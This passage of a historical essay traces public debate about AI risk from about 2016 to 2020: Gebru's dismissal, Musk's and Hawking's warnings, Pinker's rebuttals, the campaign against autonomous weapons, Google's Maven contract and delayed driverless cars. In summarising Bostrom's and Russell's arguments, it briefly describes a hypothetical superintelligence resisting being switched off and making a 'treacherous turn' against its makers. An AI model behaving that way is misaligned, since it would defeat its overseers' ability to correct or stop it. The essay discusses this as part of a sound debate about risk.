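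*Bridging the gap* suggested the more modest aim, borrowed from legal theory, of agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, both sides might support independent testing of AI systems before release, one because it would reveal bias and the other because it would provide practice for testing more dangerous systems.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, still described the two sides, now usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety", as struggling over attention and funding. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, while the safety papers mostly focused on anticipating what more capable systems might do. Both discussed transparency and weak governance at length. All the ethics papers came from two conferences that began in 2018, while safety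 research still had no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

### The dismissal of Timnit Gebru

By 2020 Gebru was at Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team on the ethics of AI. That autumn the two of them, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the large language models that Google and its rivals were building. These programs learn to predict text from large amounts of writing. *Stochastic Parrots*, which did not discuss extinction, warned that the models used a great deal of energy and absorbed prejudices from the internet, and that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding.

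Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including explaining who had objected and why. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how the company treated women and minority staff. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the paper had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

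More than 2,000 Google employees and thousands of outside researchers signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru.

The dismissal probably deepened the divide between people concerned with near-term harms and those concerned with long-term ones, even though neither side of the quarrel was defending research on extinction. Many people who studied bias took it to show that a company would tolerate criticism only until it reached the company's most valuable products, and that company-funded research was therefore suspect. Much of the technical work on long-term safety took place inside companies such as OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, which were building the systems that their own researchers worried about.

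The dismissal also made Gebru one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. In December 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, funded by charitable foundations, so that researchers could study AI's effects without depending on technology companies. She later became a prominent opponent of people who prioritized extinction risk, and in 2022 she argued in Wired that their wealthy backers were promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. It is hard to know how much of that opposition came from her experience at Google, since Crawford and others had called concern about extinction a distraction four years before she left.

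## Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as messengers, 2016 to 2018

Most people still heard the warning about extinction from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom did AI research. Reporters quoted Joy Buolamwini on biased software, by contrast, because she had tested it. Researchers who analysed tweets about AI from 2007 to 2018 found that people mostly linked its dangers with existential risk, and that this link became popular only in the last months of 2014. They attributed its rise to public statements by prominent people rather than to any disaster.

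The effect of a warning from famous people depends heavily on what the public thinks of them. Carl Hovland's group at Yale, which pioneered the study of persuasion around 1950, divided a speaker's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Critics could question Hawking's expertise, since he was a physicist, but he had no obvious stake in AI. They could question Musk's expertise and also his trustworthiness, because he sold cars that relied on AI and had helped to found an AI company.

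### The appeal to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Nevada's governor, Brian Sandoval, asked with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs. According to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), Musk answered that robots would do everything better than people, but that jobs were not his only worry. He called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) noted that he also told the governors he had access to the most advanced AI.

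Musk had favoured some oversight of AI since 2014, and now argued that it had to come early. Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people, and he thought that with AI this would be too late. In remarks quoted by International Business Times, he said that the danger seemed "ethereal" and that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people". He was right that it is hard to act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, but his example resembled scenes from the kind of film that Bostrom had said would mislead people.

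The governors had little to act on either. When Doug Ducey of Arizona objected to regulating something before anyone knew exactly what it was, Musk sensibly replied that the government should begin by learning more about AI, but this gave state legislatures no bill to pass.

According to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017), Musk first asked some governors at the meeting to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Wanting fewer rules for car sales is consistent with wanting more for AI, but the governors heard his warning about the end of civilisation just after he had asked for a commercial favour.

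### The quarrel with Zuckerberg

Eight days later, Mark Zuckerberg took questions in a live Facebook broadcast. Clifford reported that a viewer who had seen an interview with Musk asked Zuckerberg for his thoughts on AI. Zuckerberg said that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and that he found it "pretty irresponsible". He added that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. On 25 July, Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

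Neither man had addressed the other's argument. Musk had asked for oversight of advanced AI, not an end to driverless cars, which his own company was developing. In his reply, he gave no reason to think a superintelligence would be hard to control.

The press treated the exchange as a fight between two billionaires over who knew more about AI. *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) began with "Popcorn, please" and described Musk's tweet as the latest punch in a continuing fight. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Billionaire bun fight* mentioned "killer AI", but only as the subject of a spat. Zuckerberg then posted that a Facebook AI paper had won a prize at a computer vision conference, which Fortune (2017) took as a retort to Musk.

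Extinction risk had lacked new events for reporters to cover, and the feud supplied one with each insult. It probably got the subject into publications that would not have run a piece on Bostrom's argument. But a reader could follow the feud without learning why anyone thought AI might be dangerous, and could take a side based on which man seemed more likeable.

Musk kept warning about AI through the summer, though increasingly about what people would do with it. In August he signed an open letter about autonomous weapons, and in September he tweeted that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

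### Pinker's objections

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, made a more substantial attack in his February 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which argued that human life had been improving by most measures and that people underrated this progress. The book included a chapter on existential threats, and Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* presented his case on AI to a wider audience.

Pinker thought that people who feared a machine takeover had confused intelligence with a will to power. He argued that the two go together in humans only because both evolved. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* similarly argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. This is a good answer to the *Terminator* films but a weak one to Bostrom, whose reasons for expecting a machine to resist being switched off did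 not depend on a survival instinct.

Pinker also objected to the paperclip machine. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quoted him as saying that a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and put it in charge. Whether the machine is stupid depends on whether intelligence includes having sensible goals. Even if it does, the machine could still be very good at achieving its goal.

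The second half of Pinker's argument is stronger because it concerns what engineers would do. They test their products, and a company has little reason to release one that ignores its customers' interests. But a badly chosen goal can get past their tests, as it did in the hospital program that used low costs as a sign of good health. Its makers could repair that program, which supports Pinker's confidence in ordinary engineering but does not answer Bostrom's fear of a treacherous turn.

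Pinker also thought that warnings of doom did harm. In an essay for the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, he wrote that "moaning that we're doomed" would not make the world safer. *Harvard psychologist*, in Becker's Hospital Review, highlighted his comparison of some modern threats to the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored years as two digits. Few failed, but companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand. People still disagree about how much of that work was necessary, so Y2K could be an example of needless panic or of a warning that worked.

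Many people who worked on AI safety also disliked talk of doom. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, recalled them making clear that hyperbole about AI could be very harmful. He thought their outlook was largely compatible with Pinker's, since they expected AI to bring great progress and wanted to reduce a small chance of disaster. If so, Pinker's complaint applied better to Musk than to the researchers, who could not stop him from being the best-known voice for their cause.

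On a Wired podcast that month, Pinker said that if Musk were serious about the threat, he would stop building self-driving cars. NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker Over the Future* quoted Pinker calling Musk "the world's most energetic purveyor" of AI. Musk answered on 27 February that humanity was in deep trouble if even Pinker could not tell narrow AI, such as a car's, from general AI with an open-ended goal.

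Musk was right about the distinction. Morris (2018) wrote in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* that even a perfect self-driving car would have nothing like a mind that could decide to hurt people. Morris also pointed out that Pinker was a psychologist and linguist, not a technologist, though that standard would have disqualified Hawking too.

### OpenAI and the nuclear comparison

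The charge of hypocrisy was harder to dismiss in the case of OpenAI, though Musk could reply that he had helped start it because he wanted advanced AI to be developed carefully. On 20 February 2018, a week before his tweet about Pinker, OpenAI announced that he was leaving its board but would keep donating and advising. It said that staying on the board could create a conflict of interest as Tesla did more work on AI.

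The official explanation for Musk's departure was incomplete. In 2024, during a legal dispute with him, OpenAI said that he had wanted majority ownership and control of the company, and published emails in which he favoured attaching it to Tesla. The public did not know this in 2018. But even by the official explanation, the most famous person warning about AI was leaving a non-profit he had founded to make AI safe, because his car company was competing in the same field.

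On 11 March Musk appeared at South by Southwest, a technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas. In 2014 he had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and now he called it "far more dangerous than nukes". He said nobody would let just anyone build nuclear warheads, so it was "insane" that AI had no regulatory oversight, International Business Times India reported. He wanted a public body that could see what developers were doing and make sure they did it safely.

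The comparison with nuclear weapons explains why a libertarian-sounding businessman might want regulation, but it does not show that the danger from AI is real. Warheads had already destroyed two cities, and inspectors could count them, but nobody had built a superintelligence. Musk's fuller remarks were more careful than the headlines. Syrmopoulos, in *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*, quoted him as saying that narrow AI would cost jobs and improve weapons but was "not a species-level risk", whereas superintelligence was.

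Musk was scathing about specialists who disagreed, saying they "think they know more than they do" and pointing to their poor record of predicting progress in Go (Lepitak, 2018, *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads*). AlphaGo was a fair example of experts being too cautious, but that is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in general, including Musk's own. CIO Dive reported that he claimed at the same event that self-driving cars would be 100–200% safer by the end of 2019.

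### Hawking's last statements

Hawking had become more measured since telling the BBC in 2014 that AI could end the human race. In October 2016, when Cambridge opened a research centre on the future of intelligence, he said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He said much the same in November 2017 at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. That month he also told Wired that he feared AI might replace humans altogether.

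Hawking's clearest statement was closer to Bostrom's argument than anything Musk had said about demons. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", he wrote, because a superintelligent system would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs. He first gave this answer on Reddit in October 2015, and Nerlich found The Independent quoting it in 2017. Pinker's point about the will to power doesn't apply to this argument, because a competent machine could cause harm without such a will.

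Hawking died on 14 March 2018, aged 76, three days after Musk's appearance in Austin. His last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out that October. Its chapter on whether AI would outsmart people reused much of the 2014 article in The Independent, including the message from an alien civilisation, and repeated the line about competence. A good deal of the publicity went instead to his views on God and his prediction that the rich would create genetically engineered "superhumans", and he could no longer give interviews that might have directed attention back to AI.

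### Musk gives up

On 6 September 2018 Musk spent two and a half hours on the comedian Joe Rogan's podcast. Asked whether AI was one of his main worries, he said it worried him less than before, mostly because he had become more fatalistic. He had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it but said, according to The Singju Post's transcript, "This was futile." He thought AI might turn out well or badly, but people would not control it. He expected the most likely danger before that point to be people using AI against each other.

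Musk's explanation was that regulation is slow. Carmakers had fought seat-belt rules for more than a decade, he said, even though the figures plainly showed that belts saved lives. Regulators acted only after many people had died, and he thought they would not have that much time with AI.

Musk still had a remedy, but it was now one of his own companies. Neuralink, unveiled in 2017, was developing implants to connect brains to computers. He told Rogan that people can take in images quickly but can send information out only as fast as their thumbs can type, so a faster link might let them merge with AI instead of competing with it. "If you can't beat it, join it", he said. Musk may have started Neuralink because he sincerely believed this, but he also had a commercial interest in saying it. It is also unclear how a faster connection would help if the AI had the wrong goals.

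Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI* reported what Musk had said about AI. Fortune's *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018), a Bloomberg story, mentioned AI only in its headline and in a list of topics. It dealt mainly with the marijuana he had smoked during the recording and his failed plan to take Tesla private. In August he had tweeted that he had the funding to buy out shareholders at $420 a share. He dropped the plan 17 days later, by which time the US Securities and Exchange Commission had subpoenaed him.

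These troubles took attention that might have gone to his views on AI. Nobody measured whether they also made people believe him less about AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment that June, the warning with Musk's quotation had moved opinion slightly more than the one with Hawking's, which suggests that Musk's name did not yet make a warning less persuasive. But the two messages also differed in content, and the experiment tested neither without its quotation, so it cannot show what either name added.

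### Why nobody took Hawking's place

Others with better credentials were making the same case. In June 2016, Stuart Russell answered the usual objections in a Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. He wrote that people who expected to just switch off a superintelligent machine were assuming it would be too stupid to think of that. He answered the claim that such a machine would never exist by recalling that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The example shows that an eminent scientist can be confidently wrong, though most claims that something is impossible are not refuted so quickly.

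Russell was an authority on AI, but few people outside the field knew his name. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, was better known, and Nerlich found that he appeared often in British coverage of existential risk. But he was less famous than Hawking and less alarmed about AI in particular. He later said that people were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from AI.

Reporters' habits also made it hard for new voices to get coverage. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 British and American news outlets had mentioned the 150 most-cited academic AI researchers in each country, up to September 2019. The ten most-mentioned researchers accounted for 77% of mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the researchers in each country were never mentioned. Academic citations made no detectable difference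 to how often researchers were mentioned, but the 16% with ties to a company received 65% of the mentions.

Journalists explained to the researchers that they were short of time and went back to people who had given them good quotes before. Some also reused quotes from other outlets. The counts go back to 1980 and leave out anyone who was not an academic AI specialist, so they cannot show what happened after Hawking's death. But they do suggest that the best-qualified scientist would not automatically replace a famous one in the press.

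Musk remained prominent in AI coverage. Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reported that 12% of AI articles in six British news outlets over eight months referred to him. Nearly 60% of all the AI articles were about companies' products, announcements and projects. Only some of the references to Musk can have concerned extinction, since a mention in a story about Tesla would also count.

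### Did fame help the cause?

In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos repeated his doubts about how much Musk and Hawking knew about AI. In his earlier paper, he had traced warnings like theirs from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. He saw this as a reason to bring more of them into policymaking. Someone worried about extinction could find the same result encouraging, because a few famous people had got officials to notice a danger that specialists had discussed for years without much effect.

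Fame also helped introduce the argument to new readers. Two months after Musk's appearance in Austin, the festival's magazine opened an article on AI with his fears. Few editors would have built it around a remark by Bostrom. The article, *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco 2018), went on to explain what a superintelligence was and told readers that, according to many experts, children alive today would see one.

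Neither Crépel and Cardon's count nor Nerlich's shows a sharp fall in coverage in 2018, when Hawking died and Musk gave up on warning people, as there should have been if coverage had depended entirely on the two men. Part of the reason may be that a famous person's warning stays in circulation after the person stops repeating it. One tabloid reporter told the Reuters Institute's researchers that he rewrote material someone else had gathered, and anyone working that way could go on quoting Hawking after his death.

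## Autonomous weapons and Google's military contract

Musk and Hawking also signed appeals against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Several people and organisations that had warned of extinction led this campaign, but here they warned that people would use narrow AI to kill, and they wanted a treaty to prevent this.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

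Most advanced armies already have missiles that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen. Many also have defences that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a human operator would be too slow. A fully autonomous weapon searches an area itself and attacks what it finds. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, explained these differences in the Future of Life Institute podcast *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). His example of full autonomy was the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s. Israel had sold it to several countries, but few armed forces relied on anything like it.

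Scharre complained that people used the term for very different things, from "a Roomba with a gun on it" to the Terminator. This ambiguity was a problem for diplomats, who never agreed on a definition, but it did little to deter headline writers. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) collected some of their headlines, including one in The Sun about a South Korean university's "killer AI robot army that could destroy humanity". The university had opened a research centre with an arms company and denied that it was developing such weapons.

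The name "killer robots" also suited campaigners. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began work in 2013. Some of its leaders had helped win treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. The campaign also had a precedent for banning a weapon in advance, because governments had agreed in 1995 to prohibit blinding lasers.

Autonomous weapons had almost no known victims at the time, and in that respect they resembled superintelligence more than biased software. The campaign against them still attracted years of coverage, which suggests that an AI danger could hold reporters' attention without known victims if it was easy to picture and campaigners had a specific demand.

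### Two open letters

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, announced the first letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. The Future of Life Institute helped organise the letter (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). The signers asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter gives the example of armed quadcopters that hunt for people matching a description, and excludes cruise missiles and drones with human pilots (Future of Life Institute, 2015, *Autonomous Weapons*).

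The letter mainly argued that if one major power developed autonomous weapons, others would follow in an arms race, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for anyone to buy. The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 20,171 signers, more than twice as many as the January letter on AI safety had. Of these, 2,981 were AI or robotics researchers. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) noted that two of the centre's founders had signed, along with its advisers Hawking, Musk and Russell.

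In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries wrote the second letter, which was addressed to the United Nations, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The founders included Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than its press release, which said the group wanted a ban.

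The founders were writing to a group of government experts that had not yet met. Wareham (2018) explains in *Report on Activities*, the campaign's account of that year, that the UN process had run short of money because countries had not paid their dues. Brazil owed most of the debt and had paid nothing since 2010. It paid later in 2017, and the experts met in November. Brazil called for a ban at the meeting.

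### *Slaughterbots*

Russell wanted a film because he thought officials did not understand what worried him. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder 2017), he described meeting a very senior official at the US Defense Department. The official had consulted experts and assured him there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, which was not what Russell had been warning about.

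The Future of Life Institute paid for the film, *Slaughterbots*, which lasts less than eight minutes. In it, a company executive shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm. The drone recognises a face, flies to the forehead of a dummy and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. The executive boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. Russell appears at the end to say that the technology already exists.

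On 13 November 2017, the opening day of the experts' meeting in Geneva, Russell showed the film at an event the campaign organised there. Wareham credited it with much of the press coverage over the next two weeks. By late December it had more than 2 million views.

The film's argument is that autonomous drones allow attacks on a larger scale because they don't need pilots. An army that wants to send out 10,000 ordinary drones at once needs thousands of pilots, whereas with autonomous drones, the number of people an attacker can kill depends mainly on how many drones the attacker can afford. Russell compared this to Google serving a billion customers without a billion employees. He was less concerned about robotic tanks because a new tank costs about $9 million and, he told Breaking Defense, there are "far cheaper ways to flatten a city".

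### Scharre's objections

Scharre, by then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a critique that December, the opening of which CNAS reprinted as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought the film was effective propaganda but a poor argument for a ban. He agreed that engineers could build the drones, but doubted that governments would mass-produce them as weapons of mass destruction. He thought some defences would probably work, because armies were already developing ways to jam, net and shoot down small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also thought governments could probably keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and doubted that terrorists could coordinate attacks on such a scale.

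He also argued that a treaty would not stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude weapons. It might not even cover the drones in the film, because they targeted people quite precisely.

Russell's best answer was to the claim that a ban would be useless against terrorists. Anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons online, he told Crowder, but the treaty against them keeps large quantities off the market. A group with a few dozen drones has little reason to make them autonomous, because human pilots fly them better. Autonomy matters when someone wants tens of thousands, and a treaty could stop companies from making that many. But armies were likely to find cheap drones more useful than they had found chemical weapons, so governments would have more reason to refuse a drone treaty or cheat on it.

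Russell was less persuasive on defences. He said he knew of no effective ones but acknowledged that some of the relevant work was classified. In January 2018 he and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute argued in a long published reply that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction.

CNAS (2018) quotes Scharre's reply that people who agreed about the technology could still disagree about how politics and institutions would respond to it. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018), he cited a recent attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He expected larger attacks with more autonomy, though probably not mass destruction by non-state groups.

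The war in Ukraine later gave some support to both Russell's and Scharre's arguments. Both armies used small explosive drones in enormous numbers after 2022, as Russell might have expected from their low price. But people piloted most of them in the first years of the war, and soldiers hung nets over roads to catch them, a defense similar to the chicken wire Scharre had suggested.

### The talks in Geneva

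Countries had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Eighty-six countries attended a meeting of experts in November 2017, and by the end of it 22 supported a ban. Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed even a political agreement without legal force, and the experts agreed to meet again.

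In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The main ones were that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Few governments had disputed either point, and the principles left open how much control a person must have over an attack.

Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* describes the disagreement that remained in 2021. Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the laws of war require value judgements that people cannot delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that those laws do not explicitly require a human, and that machines might sometimes help armies obey them. Several delegations also worried that targeting software would reproduce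 social bias, a concern critics had already raised about COMPAS and facial recognition.

A draft report that year proposed that a new group should "negotiate an instrument", but the proposal was dropped by the end of the meeting's last day. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) blamed a few countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) singled out India and Cuba as objecting to most of the draft. Cuba had supported a ban since 2014, so not all the objectors were trying to protect their own weapons programmes.

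Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the treaty's members held their five-yearly review on 17 December 2021 and agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022. Russell had told Crowder in 2017 that a ban within ten years was less likely than not. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in another final report in November 2026. The talks will continue until 2028.

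Public opinion favoured the campaigners. In January 2017 the polling company Ipsos found that 56% of adults in 23 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. It found 61% opposed in 26 countries in December 2018, and 62% in 28 countries about two years later. Because the lists of countries differed, these figures are better evidence of steady opposition than of a rise. About two-thirds of the opponents in 2018 said that machines should not be allowed to kill.

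That opposition may have been fairly soft. In an experiment that the political scientist Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more willing to support autonomous weapons when they read that other countries were developing them. The Ipsos polls also measured people's opinions, not how important the issue was to them.

### Project Maven

The largest protest over military AI concerned Project Maven, a program that analyzed drone video rather than firing weapons. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 because American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained image-recognition models on footage in which people had marked objects such as vehicles and buildings. The models then marked similar objects in new video for an analyst to check.

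Google took on part of this work in 2017 without announcing it. That September, Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at its cloud business, emailed colleagues advising them to avoid mentioning AI when discussing the contract publicly. She wrote that weaponised AI was perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field and would be "red meat to the media". The New York Times published the email the following May. Li was presumably trying to predict bad headlines, so her email is slight evidence that weapons were the AI fear a technology company took most seriously in 2017.

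Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018. Google said that its software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". In April more than 3,000 employees sent a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build technology for warfare. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

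Google was right that Maven was not an autonomous weapon, since people still chose the targets. The protesters were concerned about how the analysis would be used. A program that finds a vehicle for an analyst can also help someone bomb it, and more than a thousand academics who supported the employees warned that such a system was only a short step from one that killed automatically. The step is short technically, because both systems need to recognise a target, but it is larger legally and politically, because Pentagon policy required commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

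Managers had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails showed that Google's sales team hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year.

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew its Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity. In October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Maven continued with other contractors.

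Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, and a DeepMind representative had told the Geneva meeting in 2017 that the company supported a ban.

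### The same people, a different danger

The Future of Life Institute saw work on autonomous weapons as practice for dealing with existential risks. Its podcast host asked how the world could manage the long-term dangers of AI if it could not even agree that a machine should not decide to kill. Scharre thought this view was logical for someone who believed in those dangers, because diplomats and scientists who had worked together once would find it easier to do so again. But he said the stakes for autonomous weapons were "certainly not existential" unless someone connected AI to the launch of nuclear missiles. He also said that existential risk from AI rarely came up among policymakers in Washington.

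The campaign therefore kept some of the people who feared extinction in the news, but it drew public attention to a different problem. Every drone in *Slaughterbots* does what its owner wants, so better alignment would not have prevented the killings. Bostrom's paperclip machine destroys humanity even though its makers meant no harm. A ban on autonomous weapons would still allow companies to build an unarmed machine of that kind.

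Russell tried to keep the two subjects apart. He agreed to interviews only if the publication promised not to illustrate them with a Terminator, which Fortson found slightly ironic from the man behind *Slaughterbots*. Newspapers often combined the subjects anyway, as The Sun did with its robot army. Newspapers published fewer critical stories about killer robots in 2019, but a reader who worried about killer robots in 2018 might have had either danger in mind, or both, so it is hard to say how far one fear had replaced the other.

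## Missed forecasts for driverless cars and doubts about AI progress

Driverless cars must recognise people and move among them on their own, as the fictional drones in *Slaughterbots* did perfectly, but the cars fell years behind schedule. These delays, along with IBM's troubles in medicine, led some commentators to argue that AI was much less capable than the headlines of 2016 had implied and that worry about superintelligence could wait.

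### What companies forecast and delivered

Engineers distinguish a car that drives itself only in certain areas and conditions (level 4) from one that can go anywhere a person could drive (level 5). Public forecasts often blurred the two. Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*, the blog post *Where’s My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) and Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, collected some of them:

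| Who | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | "Complete autonomy" by 2017 |
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale in China by 2020 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years |
| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary | 2016 | Fully autonomous cars everywhere by 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2017 | People safely asleep in self-driving Teslas in about two years |

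None of these forecasts came true. Ford had promised an autonomous car by 2021, but in 2019 its chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", according to *There's No Such Thing as Self-Driving Cars, Not Yet Anyway* (2020).

The most advanced service belonged to Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. In May 2019 its trial in Phoenix, Arizona, was open to only 400 approved people. At the end of that year, Inverse (2019) reported that Waymo ran cars without a safety driver in a zone of about 50 square miles. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. One company therefore had a level 4 taxi service in one metropolitan area in 2020, the year in which several others had expected to transform transport.

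Specialists may have been less surprised by the missed forecasts than newspaper readers were. In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, bet at even odds that people in ten American cities would be able to hail a self-driving car by July 2023. He found about a dozen takers, and lost. The three people he spoke to who worked on the technology had thought his optimism was crazy. In *Self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) blamed the impression of wild optimism on company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. But he was recalling private conversations, and some people in the industry had been hopeful too. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project, had hoped his son would never need a driving licence, but by 2019 he expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly, over "30 to 50 years".

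### Why the last stretch took so long

Better image recognition in the 2010s drove much of the optimism about driverless cars, according to *It's 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?* (2020). Neural networks do best in situations that resemble many of their training examples. Most driving is like that, but cars also encounter rare situations, such as an overturned lorry, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a person in fancy dress.

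Each kind of odd situation on the road is rare, but there are many kinds. If there were 10,000 kinds and each occurred once in 10 million miles, a car would meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average, but engineers would typically have to record 10 million miles to see a particular kind even once.

The safety standard is also very high. About 1.1 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate, r, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be e^(−rn), which falls below 5% once n exceeds about 3/r, or roughly 270 million miles. A company would need that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers, and a major change to the software would weaken the evidence. Uber was struggling to get its test cars through 13 miles between interventions by a safety driver.

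Demonstrations hid this gap. Rahtz pointed out in the newsletter *AI Matters* that as early as 2015 one talented hacker could build a car good enough for a demonstration. Most of the work is in getting from there to a car that needs no supervision, and until then a person has to watch a machine that almost always drives correctly.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

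The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software sorted moving objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other", then predicted each one's path from its category and earlier positions. Uber had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched repeatedly between the other three categories and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

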